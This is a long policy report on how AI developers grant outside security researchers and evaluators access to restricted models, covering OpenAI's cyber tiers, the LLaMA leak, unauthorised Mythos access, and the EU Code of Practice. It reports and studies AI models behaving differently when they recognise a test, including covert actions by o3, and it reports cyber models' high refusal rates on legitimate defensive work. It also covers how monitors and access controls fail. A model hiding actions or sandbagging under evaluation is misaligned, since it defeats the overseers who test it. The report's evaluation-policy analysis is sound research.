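In about August 2026, OpenAI removed Blue from some individual accounts when it corrected what it called a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised and invited some of the affected people to reapply under its current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access. The removals show that OpenAI can revoke approvals in bulk, and suggest that some people had been approved without a sound check.

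Customers may not resell Daybreak or pass it to their own clients, but OpenAI makes an exception for approved partners. These partners can build the models into security products and use them in client work, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. TrustedSec, a firm that simulates attacks for large companies and governments, joined the partner network in October and plans to use both tiers where approved. OpenAI vets the partner, and the partner has to judge whether a client's request is legitimate.

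### Hacktron's tests of OpenAI

On 6 November 2026 OpenAI announced that the security firm Hacktron would test its systems. Hacktron is to use Daybreak Red and focus on the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Four days earlier OpenAI had announced a separate exercise in which researchers from another firm, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models alongside OpenAI's staff to look for weaknesses.

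Hacktron had already broken into OpenAI once, on 25 July, according to *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. Its researchers took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach the company's internal code. They proved their access by proposing a harmless change to the code, then told OpenAI and stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and later paid them $6,500. It added that its bug bounty explicitly excluded testing of the community forum they had entered through.

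In the July episode, the researchers showed OpenAI their skill and how they behaved once inside, which it could not have learned from an identity check. Part of the attack fell outside OpenAI's rules, and a strict reviewer might have counted that against them. In the new arrangement, OpenAI owns the systems under test, so it can authorise the attack directly instead of relying on a customer's assurance. But it cannot give permission on behalf of the outside services, and tests of the connections could easily extend to those services.

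### The complaint about refusals and closed doors

Security researchers who attack systems to find weaknesses have reason to complain if vetting is opaque or hard to pass, and they may turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best-documented part of their complaint is that models refuse their requests. Many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that researchers persistently met refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier restricted model, which completed 57.3% of the advanced requests in its test.

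OpenAI's instructions support the criticism that its identity checks are opaque. In the weeks after the August expansion, applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and support staff could not explain or override the result, so an honest researcher rejected by mistake had no remedy. The risk of helping impostors is a poor reason to refuse a second review, especially after OpenAI's verification process had gone wrong.

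Independent researchers also have no ordinary way to get access to Red. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford it, while the open-source projects they depend on have no comparable budget. Individual maintainers can apply for Blue, but OpenAI's refusal test suggests that Blue would give them little help in proving that a serious flaw is exploitable.

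OpenAI responded to the complaint about refusals by training GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% substantially addresses it for researchers who already have Red. The company also says it wants to "democratize" access for a wider group of defenders. In February it committed $10 million in API credits, seeking teams with a record of fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Credits make the models cheaper to use but do not make it easier for a lone researcher to get into Red.

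The refusal figures do not measure how many researchers have moved to open-weight models. Researchers can also use models from OpenAI's competitors. Hacktron's team, for example, got into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude models.

### What restriction can do when others publish weights

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users or cut off their access. If an open-weight model can carry out a particular attack as well as a restricted model can, keeping the restricted model from a capable criminal does little to prevent that attack. The restriction may still stop people who lack the skill or equipment to run the open-weight model, and it keeps the restricted model's developer from assisting the crime.

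OpenAI predicted from the start, in February, that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. It also said in its cybersecurity action plan that these abilities are unlikely to remain concentrated. Its case for Daybreak is that defenders should get the best models first. O'Shei likewise thinks that restricting access gains time.

OpenAI's results suggest that the time approved defenders have before open-weight models catch up could be valuable. GPT-6 Cyber, released about three months after GPT-5.6-Cyber, raised the score on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting specified vulnerabilities, from 32.1% to 48.5%. In the Linux test, GPT-5.6 Sol produced less than a fifth as many exploits as GPT-6 Cyber. Attackers with an open-weight model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level would therefore be well behind approved defenders but could still exploit many flaws.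 Similarly, the theft of a red teamer's helpful-only model matters most when that model can do things that no downloadable model can.

The limits of Blue fit the idea of a temporary lead. Blue users get reduced refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the newer and stronger GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red. OpenAI first offered reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra only to Red customers, then extended them to Blue users within organisations approved for Red. Loosening access as a model ages makes sense if comparable models are spreading anyway, but a fixed timetable would be risky because open-weight developers may catch up faster in some kinds of attack than in others.

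Defenders gain from the lead only if they fix the vulnerabilities they find before attackers have similar tools. GPT-6 Cyber helped identify 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. In August, OpenAI was still working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix more than 400 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found in the core of a popular operating system. A small project with few maintainers may take much longer to fix that many vulnerabilities, and its users remain exposed until they install the fixes.

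## Two restricted models that reached unapproved people: LLaMA and Claude Mythos

OpenAI runs its cyber models on servers it controls, so it can withdraw them from a customer it no longer trusts. In February 2023, Meta instead gave approved researchers their own copies of its LLaMA models, and within about a week anyone could download them. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and kept the model on hosted systems, but unapproved people reportedly gained access to it on the first day.

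### How Meta approved researchers and what it gave them

LLaMA was a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study such models. In its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would consider applications case by case from academics, industry research laboratories, and people affiliated with government or civil society organisations. Applicants filled in an online form and accepted a licence that limited them to non-commercial research. Meta did not explain in the announcement how it would check applicants or how securely they had to store the files.

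Successful applicants received a download link by email. The code for running the models was already public, so a researcher with the weights and a suitable computer needed nothing more from Meta. Meta had trained the models to continue text but not to refuse harmful requests, and no classifier or monitoring system checked how they were used.

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted the weights as a torrent, which lets people who download files also pass pieces on to others. Vincent (2023) reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* that a researcher had compared the leaked files with Meta's official copy and found that they matched. Meta said that some people had tried to "circumvent the approval process" and defended its release as a balance between responsibility and openness. It did not say whether an approved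 researcher had shared the files or an impostor had used the form to gain access.

Meta sent copyright notices to websites that helped people get the models, but the notices could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. At two bytes for each weight, the largest model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, on a laptop. The software stored each weight in about half a byte, which shrank that model to roughly 4 gigabytes. Days later, researchers at Stanford University trained it to follow instructions for less than $600. Meta had no means of stopping anyone with the files from running the model in private and cheaply changing its behaviour.

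### The senators' letter

In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak. They argued that Meta should have foreseen it because the release had so few protections, and they called Meta's distribution of the model "unrestrained and permissive". They also said Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risks beforehand, and asked what it had done since.

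The senators gave the example of asking each model for a note that pretends to be from someone's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The example partly compares a finished consumer product with a research model. Refusal training would have made LLaMA less convenient for a fraudster, but only until somebody trained the refusals away.

The complaint about risk assessment is harder to answer. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports tests for bias, toxic language and false statements. These tests measure what a model tends to write, not what a criminal could do with a private copy. Meta needed to estimate that too if it could reasonably expect the weights to spread. The senators wrote about the potential for fraud, malware and harassment, but did not document crimes committed with the leaked files.

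After the leak, in July 2023, Meta released the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, under a licence that also allowed most commercial use. The release is consistent with Meta believing that the leak had done little harm, though Meta also had commercial reasons to want its models widely used.

### Who was meant to have Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that in one test the model combined four browser vulnerabilities into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandboxes, work that would typically take an expert months.

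Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos for defensive security work to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was reportedly not among them, although the National Security Agency was already using the model, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

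Anthropic also uses a few outside vendors to help develop its models, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The vendors' workers may therefore be able to access Anthropic's models without belonging to any organisation in Glasswing.

### What Anthropic confirmed and what Bloomberg reported

Anthropic confirmed in April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. It did not confirm who the users were or how they got in.

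Those details come from a Bloomberg report of 21 April, which other outlets repeated. Bloomberg's anonymous source claimed to belong to a small group that looks for unreleased AI models and communicates through a private Discord channel. The source had some access through a job at one of Anthropic's contractors. The group combined this access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies people to help train AI models, and worked out where Mythos was hosted. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* describes these steps and reports that Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

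According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, attackers breached Mercor through a compromised open-source tool, LiteLLM, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The Discord group is not known to have taken part in the attack, but it reportedly learned about Anthropic's past practices from the stolen data. The contractor's access appears to have mattered more, since knowing where a model is hosted should not be enough to use it.

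The group said it had used Mythos since 7 April, and it reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. The demonstration to Bloomberg is good evidence that someone in the group could use the model at the time, but the starting date depends more on the source's word. Hill reports in *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic's Mythos AI System* that Anthropic had not confirmed how long the access lasted or how broad it was.

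The source also said that the group wanted to play with new models, not to cause harm. Its members reportedly used Mythos to build simple websites. According to Tom's Hardware, they kept their requests mild in the hope that Anthropic would not notice them. Both accounts may be true. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied publicly.

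In its April statements, Anthropic did not say whether it had closed the route. On 2 June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would extend Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, each of which would have to meet its security requirements. Those requirements may reduce the danger of a leak from a Glasswing partner, but in April they would not have closed the reported route, which ran through a vendor that helped with development.

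### Cutting off access

A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*, 2026). The shutdown took effect worldwide within hours, according to Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). Selected partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the government lifted its restrictions four days later.

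A developer can also cut off some users and keep others. According to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), Cisco and the security firm Dragos were among the early testers who could still use the older Mythos Preview during the shutdown, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Meta could not have done this with LLaMA after March 2023. Even if it had identified whoever leaked the files and cancelled their licence, everyone else would have kept their copies.

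But a developer can only cut off an intruder it knows about. If Bloomberg's source is right, the group went on using Mythos for two weeks, although Anthropic could have removed it at once if it had known. A developer that hosts its model can also log every request, and those logs may help Anthropic reconstruct what the group did. They were less useful during the two weeks if nobody had compared them with a list of approved users. Monitoring for hacking requests would have missed a group that asked only for simple websites.

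The developer may also lack the full record when an outside company provides part of the access. According to Techopedia's *Anthropic's Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*, the reported activity appeared to involve an external development platform and not Anthropic's ordinary production service. If an outside platform recorded all its users under one shared account, Anthropic would see requests from the vendor without knowing who sent them.

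Legitimate users can also lose out when the developer keeps control. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected to the June order because it took a good defensive tool away from them, according to the Associated Press. A researcher who had downloaded LLaMA could keep using it whatever Meta or a government later decided, and could retrain it or study its internals without asking. Testers who need to see a model's internals have good reason to want the weights, though developers can show them some of what they need without handing over a copy.

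### Whether better vetting would have helped

Stricter vetting might have kept an impostor from getting LLaMA. It would have been less likely to stop an honest applicant who later decided that everyone should have the model, a view many AI researchers support. Even with good vetting, a leak becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a thousand and there are 1,000 recipients, that chance is about 63%. Better vetting that halved the risk from each person would lower it to about 39%, while giving the files to only 100 people would lower it to about 10%.

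The real probabilities are unknown, and Meta has not said how many applicants it had approved by 3 March. It later reported more than 100,000 requests for the model. With that many applicants, a developer that wants to keep its weights secret has to turn most of them away, however trustworthy they are.

The number of people with access was a problem for Mythos too. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies and thought a leak was bound to happen. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but that does not follow from this case, in which the users reportedly got in through a contractor's job.

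Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners did not affect that contractor. Vetting the contractor's staff might have helped, but the person apparently had a real job and a legitimate reason for some access. A background check can find a criminal record or a false identity, but it is unlikely to reveal that someone is curious about unreleased models and belongs to a private chat group of people who share that interest.

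### Narrower access and better handling of credentials

Narrower access would have protected LLaMA most reliably. Meta could have kept the weights and let researchers send requests to a hosted model, but this would have prevented the retraining and close inspection that many of them wanted. Meta could also have handed over only the smallest version, or started with a few laboratories that agreed to keep the files on secured machines. Better handling of credentials would have helped much less. Limiting a download link to one use by one named person keeps strangers from using it, but doesn't affect what that person does with the files afterwards.

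The reported facts suggest that Mythos lacked least-privilege controls. Few jobs at a vendor are likely to require an unreleased model that the developer considers too dangerous to sell. If the group could indeed use other unreleased models, the vendor's permissions were probably too broad in general, not just for Mythos. Anthropic could have limited those permissions itself by approving each person for each model, whatever the vendor's rules were.

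Better credential handling would probably also have helped, because a whole group reportedly used the contractor's access. A developer can tie each credential to one person and one device, and accept requests only from approved networks, as OpenAI does for businesses that use GPT-6 Cyber through its API. An employee could still misuse the model at work, but could not easily share access with friends elsewhere. After the Mercor breach, Anthropic also had reason to assume that outsiders knew more about its systems and to check that none of its models relied on an obscure location for protection. Public reports do not establish whether it checked this before 7 April.

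## The European code of practice and three proposed levels of access

Meta and Anthropic each decided who could have LLaMA and Mythos, and on what terms. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives developers common terms for outside testers. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

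The chapter on safety and security covers only models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting assumed that these rules would cover 5 to 15 companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed this chapter. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, has used the Code to assess external testing at eight developers. Four of them (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

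### When a developer needs independent evaluators

Signatories to the European code of practice must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before release, they must evaluate the model themselves and have independent outsiders evaluate it too, with two exceptions. The full text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

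A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The developer makes this comparison itself, and must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, find that the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk.

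The other exception applies if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations do this work, so a developer could search in good faith and still find no qualified evaluators. But stricter security requirements reduce the number of evaluators who qualify, which makes the exception easier to claim.

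A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the relevant danger, experience of testing models, suitable information security and, if it will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them. The Code suggests evidence of expertise, such as a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method or three years' work in the field. An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions.

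The term "financial dependence" is open to interpretation. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would presumably count as dependent, while one that charges a fee for a single evaluation might not. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and some suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

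### What evaluators should receive

Signatories must give evaluators "adequate access" to the model. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind log-probabilities) and chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model. Evaluators should also get relevant information about training data and earlier tests, enough computing power, and help finding refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, not as a fixed minimum.

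The Code also requires evaluations to elicit at least as much capability from the model as the relevant misusers could. If those misusers could fine-tune the model, an evaluation that used only prompts would probably not meet this requirement.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought and the corresponding version with the fewest mitigations. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Developers may provide this access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. They must publish their criteria for assessing applications, which would partly address the complaint that OpenAI and others don't explain their standards for choosing testers. The criteria can be stricter for the version with the fewest mitigations.

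Signatories also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing models or publishing the results. The promise resembles the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but also covers models with reduced safeguards because the developer has approved the evaluators in advance. Evaluators lose this protection if, for example, they intentionally create a significant risk to public safety or ignore the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

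### The security conditions

Developers who give evaluators deeper access must consider the risk to the model's security and take appropriate precautions. For unreleased weights, they must also keep a register of every copy, encrypt the copies, authorise each person and program that can reach them, and review those permissions at least every six months. These protections should withstand insiders and a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

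Developers must also run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control them, and the rules on outside evaluators do not remove this duty. The duty does not appear to cover a tester who uses a helpful-only model through a well-protected API, because that tester cannot reach the weights. A developer that wants to screen such testers must do so under the general duty to take appropriate precautions, and the Code does not describe how.

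### What the Commission can now enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The EU's plan to delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems did not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

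The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission enforces it. Following the Code is one way to meet that duty. A company that has not signed the Code may use another method, but it must convince the AI Office that the method works.

On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests to leading developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at AI laboratories (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* has the technology commissioner's account). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety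 incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission has few people to judge the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), developers still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and nobody compels them to disclose those decisions. A developer can likewise give evaluators very little and still call it "adequate access". The AI Office is still asking what access would suit embedded assessors, and plans a workshop on such assessors for January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

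### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to make the requirement more precise. They refer to "appropriate" access, which is not the Code's exact phrase, though the Code's glossary defines "appropriate". A measure can be appropriate because it is best practice (what developers generally accept as the best method), state of the art (at the forefront of research), or even more innovative. The researchers propose a level of access for each standard.

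The proposed levels separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, because more of one cannot fully replace another. An evaluator who has read everything about the training data but can see only the model's outputs may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. An evaluator with many internal reports and only three days to work will not get through them all. More access can partly make up for less time, since log-probabilities let an evaluator reach a reliable result from fewer samples.

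| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Outputs and raw reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a helpful-only version, and classifiers on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities and classifier responses | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients, logits and classifiers, and fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines |
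| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, and the design and performance of safety filters | AL1 plus tool settings and detailed test methods | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

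**AL1** lets evaluators find obvious weaknesses and tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. This removes some false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous capability. Evaluators can still miss abilities that only unusual prompts or further training would bring out. The main security problem is misuse of the helpful-only version.

**AL2** gives evaluators better measurements and a way to draw out hidden abilities. Suppose a model picks a harmful option in a multiple-choice test once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who samples 100 answers has about a 90% chance (0.999<sup>100</sup>) of never seeing it. If the model answers immediately with a single letter, an evaluator with access to log-probabilities can read the 0.1% from one query. The advantage is smaller for a model that reasons at length first, because the evaluator still has to sample the reasoning.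 Better precision also reduces false positives, in which a lucky run makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks, given an API, non-disclosure agreements and a division of duties among the evaluator's staff. This understates the risk of fine-tuning. A tester who can train a model on any data could make it better at a particular crime, and the training set would be useful to anyone who stole it. Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that such material could aid misuse. Developers should keep the fine-tuned models on their own servers and delete them after the test.

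**AL3** lets evaluators look inside the network for deception or deliberate underperformance and alter its internal state to see how its behaviour changes. It should produce the fewest false negatives, but the evidence comes from models with published weights. It also needs the most security, because an evaluator with enough activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model or, in some cases, its weights. The researchers would therefore keep the model behind an API or have evaluators work on site. They do not rate the risk of each type of access, though a taskforce at RUSI, a British security think tank, has done so.

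These levels may not match the Code's requirements. Charnock and colleagues present AL1 as the minimum for advanced models, but the Code requires at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities and gives fine-tuning, which AL1 does not include, as an example. The Code also lists activations and gradients as part of adequate access where appropriate, while the researchers place full access to them beyond the state of the art. A developer that offers only AL1 for a powerful new model would therefore be taking a legal risk. The researchers say that following best practice or even the state of the art may not be enough to comply.

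Brundage and colleagues propose a broader check called frontier AI auditing, in which auditors use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and examine its practices as well as its models. Their four assurance levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions, unlike access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what the evaluator received. A developer could therefore grant AL3 access for one test and still give outsiders little assurance about how it runs the company.

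### How little access evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators usually saw only a model's outputs, sometimes with its reasoning, and had days rather than weeks to work. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, as they did with Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs in three weeks or less. The researchers found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. So even AL1, which they present as current best practice, allows more time than evaluators got in the cases they document.

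Evaluators also received little information and often could not verify it. OpenAI, for instance, gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. No leading developer appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

Individual developers have granted some of the access in AL2, including fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let the British and American institutes test several versions of their safeguards. These examples suggest that AL2 is technically feasible, but they don't show that any one developer has provided all of it for the same test. The researchers relied on public information, so they may have missed more generous private arrangements.

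### Apollo Research's case for looking inside

The oldest argument for access to a model's internals is that it helps evaluators find hidden capabilities. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with the auditing institute AVERI, adds that models may behave well because they recognise a test. It argues that if evaluators cannot tell from the outputs when this happens, they need to look inside the model.

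There is good evidence that models sometimes recognise tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark, like GPT-5.5, have speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to find out whether such thoughts changed its behaviour. The rate of covert actions, in which the model hides what it is doing, rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being tested and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted them.

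This experiment shows that test results can make a model look safer than it is, but it doesn't justify Apollo's instruction to assume that recognition "is always present" and materially affects every black-box result. The researchers only had to read and edit the model's reasoning, so they didn't need its activations or weights. But a tester who can write part of a model's reasoning may be able to get it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, so a developer would want to restrict the feature to the agreed tests.

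Outputs alone may also fail to reveal that a model has recognised a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview with probes, which are small programs that look for a particular pattern in a model's activations, and a tool that translates activations into words. It found signs of unspoken test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated recognition. Another Anthropic method found such signs 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test.

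These figures are weaker evidence than the o3 experiment. Researchers build a probe like this by comparing the activations from contrasting sets of prompts, so it may respond because a prompt looks artificial, whether or not the model has drawn any conclusion from that. Anthropic has partly addressed this by suppressing the relevant patterns in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, after which some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Anthropic did all of this work on its own models. A developer could argue on security grounds that it should run the probes itself and give outsiders only the scores.

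Apollo's conclusion that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals depends on how far they can trust the developer to examine those internals for them. If the developer chooses the probe, runs it and reports the score, outside evaluators can't check the most important part of the test. Apollo therefore wants them to have access to activations whenever they can reasonably suspect that the model recognizes the test or is deliberately underperforming. It also asks that they have access to any control the developer uses to make a model less aware of being tested, and the same access as the developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

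The security objection is strongest here, because activations can help someone reconstruct the model, and controlling its internal state might also weaken its refusals. Apollo suggests only that sensitive tests could take place in isolated environments, and leaves the details to future research. It does not discuss dishonest testers or stolen logins. Apollo specialises in tests for deception and would benefit from the access it recommends, though that does not make its evidence wrong.

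Still, Apollo asks for less access than "white-box" suggests. Its minimum list includes raw reasoning, fine-tuning, models with reduced safeguards and intermediate activations, but not a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues class observing activations without changing them as grey-box access. To let an evaluator reduce test awareness, the developer could supply a switch with a fixed setting that turns down only that pattern. With access limited in this way, the argument is convincing for tests of deception. It is a much weaker reason to give access to the internals for a test of whether a model knows how to grow a pathogen, because a helpful-only version and fine-tuning address the main difficulty there.

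### Examining internals without taking the weights

With a restricted interface, evaluators send requests to the developer's servers and receive selected internal values. The Code recommends limiting how much data such interfaces can send out. If a model's weights filled one terabyte, a thief limited to one gigabyte a day would need almost three years to copy them. But if the model had 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the activations for one token would take up two megabytes. An honest evaluator downloading all of them would reach the daily limit after 500 tokens, about a page of text.

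One solution is for evaluators to send their probes to the developer's servers and receive only the scores, which would let them examine millions of tokens under the same limit. The developer would have to inspect each probe to make sure it did not extract other data, and the evaluators could not explore the activations freely. Misuse of a helpful-only model remains possible, and the developer can see every request.

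On-site work allows freer exploration. Evaluators can use the developer's machines in a closed room, with no outside connection and no way to carry files away. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, staff screening and reading rooms for confidential documents. But visitors can remember what they learn, and a badly supervised visitor could become an insider threat. On-site work is also expensive for evaluators based far from the developer, and the developer controls the machines they test on.

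Secure hardware can protect both the developer's model weights and the evaluator's tests. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The chip first produces a signed record of the program it is running, which both sides can check. The developer then loads the encrypted weights, the evaluator loads the encrypted tests, and only the agreed results come out. A fault in the chip or the program could expose either side's secrets, and overly detailed results could leak information about the model. Charnock and colleagues also say that enclaves need all parties online at once, and that such tools probably have to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations.

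They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a reported score came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret. This would help an evaluator check a known result but not discover new dangers.

### Keeping the tests secret from the developer

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model would score well without being any safer. Government evaluators may also build tests from classified information. In a 2025 paper that Charnock and colleagues cite, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that external evaluation needs "mutual privacy", in which the developer protects its model and the evaluator protects its tests.

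For evaluations before release, the Code bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. After release, developers may store and analyse evaluation results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but may not train models on the test data without permission.

The pre-release rule makes abuse harder to detect, as would the guarantees against logging that UK AISI wants. Read literally, the rule covers even an automated monitor that scans requests for signs of a real attack. An enclave makes detection harder still, because it hides a criminal's requests as effectively as an honest evaluator's.

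The parties can settle this in the contract, because the Code allows monitoring with the evaluator's permission. An evaluator could agree to an automated monitor that keeps nothing unless it raises an alarm. But a monitor that flags dangerous requests would raise alarms constantly during a biology or hacking test, because those tests require such requests. It would work better if it flagged signs that someone had gone outside the agreed test, such as a login from a new place, a sudden rise in use or an attempt to reach a real computer system. The evaluator could also keep a complete encrypted log and give the key to a third party, who would release it only if there were evidence of abuse. The developer could then investigate an incident without seeing the questions from every other test.

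## The RUSI taskforce's map of threats and controls

The European code of practice and the proposed access levels mainly concern what testers need from a developer. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) started with security instead. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), lists what could go wrong with each type of access, rates the risks and proposes controls.

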